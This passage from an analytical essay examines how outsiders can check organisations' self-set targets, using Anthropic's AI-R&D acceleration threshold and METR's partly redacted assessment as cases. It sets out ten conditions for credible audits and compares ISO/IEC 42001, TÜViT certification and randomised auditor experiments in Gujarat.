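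According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly specified tasks at roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The table gives the estimates from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
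| 95 percent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because the method understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The conclusion also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one jump, with its Mythos model, and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models are evidence against this view.

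METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

Readers can see these estimates but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

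Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and it fits a policy that aims to prevent dangerous acceleration. But the company would also want to hide the same details from competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted.

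### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph in its filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

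A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Including expectations in the threshold is sensible, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already months old and safeguards that begin then are late. However, a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

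An outsider in mid-November could therefore confirm the threshold's wording, when Anthropic had changed it and what the company had announced. They could also read METR's public estimates, which made a doubling believable. Based on the same public material, Cotra thought Anthropic's observed progress had already crossed the threshold. But nobody outside Anthropic could check the forecasts it had based its decision on.

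The missing evidence matters less here than it did in August. A company that declares early that it has met a threshold of this kind takes on duties, so it has little reason to make the claim falsely, although saying "our AI is speeding up our research" may appeal to investors. Readers have more reason to ask for proof when a company says it is still below the threshold, because it then avoids those duties.

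### Ten conditions for a check that means something

Most of the failures in these cases, and in the use of ISO/IEC 9126, would have been avoidable. An outsider can rely on a check of a self-set target if ten conditions hold:

1. The organisation declares which products, models or departments the claim covers. Otherwise, it can certify its sales dashboard and let customers assume that the certificate covers its hiring software.
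2. It defines the measure, including what counts as one unit. Without a definition of "failure", the same trial of a product gave an average of 150 hours between failures or 450.
3. It writes down the measurement procedure. The government institutes that gave one model the same mathematics test got 89.9 and 96.4 percent, partly because their software extracted the answers differently.
4. Someone shows that different people get the same result. A written procedure may not achieve this, as the researchers found when their longer instructions for sorting software defects failed to improve agreement.
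5. The organisation sets the target before it sees the result. Otherwise, it can put the limit wherever the result happens to fall.
6. It records every change to the scope, measure, procedure and target, and keeps the old versions. Otherwise, a system can go from failing to passing because someone loosened the limit.
7. The auditor has sufficient access and decides what is sufficient. Otherwise, the organisation can show only the evidence that favours it.
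8. The auditor is independent and competent. An auditor may overlook a failure in the hope of being hired again, or simply not recognise it. One auditor in New York tested a hiring tool with randomly generated scores.
9. The organisation publishes the result beside the target. Otherwise, it can pay for an audit, dislike the outcome and keep it private, as some New York employers did.
10. Someone other than the organisation judges whether the target is good enough. Otherwise, a supplier that allows itself to reject 25 percent of suitable applicants will pass every year.

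The list is stricter than Annex A.4 of ISO/IEC 9126, which recommended objective and reproducible measures but did not cover targets or auditors. As with the annex, two organisations could meet every condition and still have results that cannot be compared.

Some conditions are also harder to meet than others. Any organisation can immediately declare its scope, date its target and keep old versions, at almost no cost. Showing that a measure is reproducible can take a research project, and for some AI capabilities nobody yet knows how to do it.

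Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a target that the company both set and judged itself. In February 2026, Anthropic set the goal of finding at least as many ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and wrote that it would judge success by a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

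Anthropic published the goal in advance, kept the original wording and recorded the date of completion, which is better practice than in most of the cases above. But an auditor can't check "more substantial" just by counting weaknesses. If the automated system had found 30 minor weaknesses and the outsiders 3 serious ones, two people could disagree about which set was more substantial. Anthropic also made the comparison itself.

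### How three schemes meet the conditions

The table applies the list to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research and TÜViT's maintainability certificate under SIG's criteria.

| Condition | ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic's threshold | TÜViT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | Yes, chosen by the organisation | Yes, the company's models and overall pace | Yes, with a record of the files included |
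| Defined measure | The organisation chooses | A doubling, with room to choose the index and baseline | Yes |
| Written procedure | Left to the organisation | No fixed test; Anthropic has to make an argument | Yes |
| Shown reproducibility | Required of the risk assessment, not shown to outsiders | No; estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 | Software takes the measurements, but no second laboratory uses the criteria |
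| Target set before the result | Yes, but the organisation may revise it after a test | Yes, though reworded in July 2026 | Yes |
| Recorded changes | Yes, internally | Yes, in public | Yes, by version |
| Sufficient access | The certification body decides | Wide for METR, but Anthropic could refuse requests | Full source code; the benchmark stays private |
| Independent and competent auditor | Rules on both, but the client pays | METR took no fee, but came by invitation | The laboratory's owner also advises clients |
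| Published result | The certificate, without test results | Conclusions and some estimates | Star rating, if the client agrees |
| Outside judge of the target | No | No | SIG and TÜViT set the pass mark |

TÜViT's scheme does best because it covers one characteristic that software can measure from files. It is also the only one of the three in which the firm doesn't set its own target. Anthropic's threshold does better than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on publication, but much worse on procedure. A hiring firm with a certificate could do much better by publishing its target, test procedure and results, which ISO/IEC do not forbid.

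### Levels of assurance and what they cost

Not every claim needs all ten conditions to the same degree, and two recent proposals would let audits vary in depth. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers how outsiders could check whether a developer follows its own framework. It describes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each of several questions, such as who should do the review, what they should see and what they should publish. Such a review covers the first two audit questions but does not assess whether the framework is adequate.

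*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time and with limited access. At the highest, they verify continuously, using methods that would work even if the developer tried to deceive them. Readers could judge from an audit's level how much to rely on a clean result, which they can't do from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. METR's work at Anthropic went deeper than the lowest level but fell far below the highest, because METR depended on the company's own records and its willingness to share them.

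Anthropic has announced that it plans to go further by bringing in evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. If several organisations examine the same evidence separately, readers can also find out whether auditors agree, which they could not learn from METR's assessment alone.

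One objection is that METR's kind of scrutiny costs too much. METR used two and a half people for eleven weeks, or nearly 140 working days, mainly to examine how fast research was going at one company. By Tamura's figures, an initial ISO/IEC 42001 audit typically takes between 4 and 11 days or somewhat more, and has to cover the whole management system. A small supplier of hiring software couldn't afford what METR did, and applicants wouldn't gain enough from it to justify the expense. But 140 days is a small amount of work for a company that expects its models to double the pace of AI research.

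Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing evidence than to showing it to an auditor. Certification bodies handle trade secrets under agreed safeguards, and METR saw material that Anthropic would not publish. The weakness is that Anthropic, the company being audited, decided what to redact. Someone both sides trusted could decide instead, or a government could obtain the full text. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it from Anthropic.

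ISO and IEC acknowledge in ISO/IEC 17021-1 that certification bodies get their income from client fees and that this threatens their impartiality. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR still depends on these companies because it can only examine those that agree to give it access.

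The best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, picked at random, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

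Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so the results can't be due to better plants choosing them. This makes the evidence much stronger than that from the studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeated measurements.

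The repeated measurements were possible because the plants had a common legal limit and a known way to measure emissions. Checking an auditor of hiring software in the same way would first require the supplier's measurement procedure. A regulator would also need the power to assign the auditor, but under ISO/IEC 42001 the client still chooses its own.
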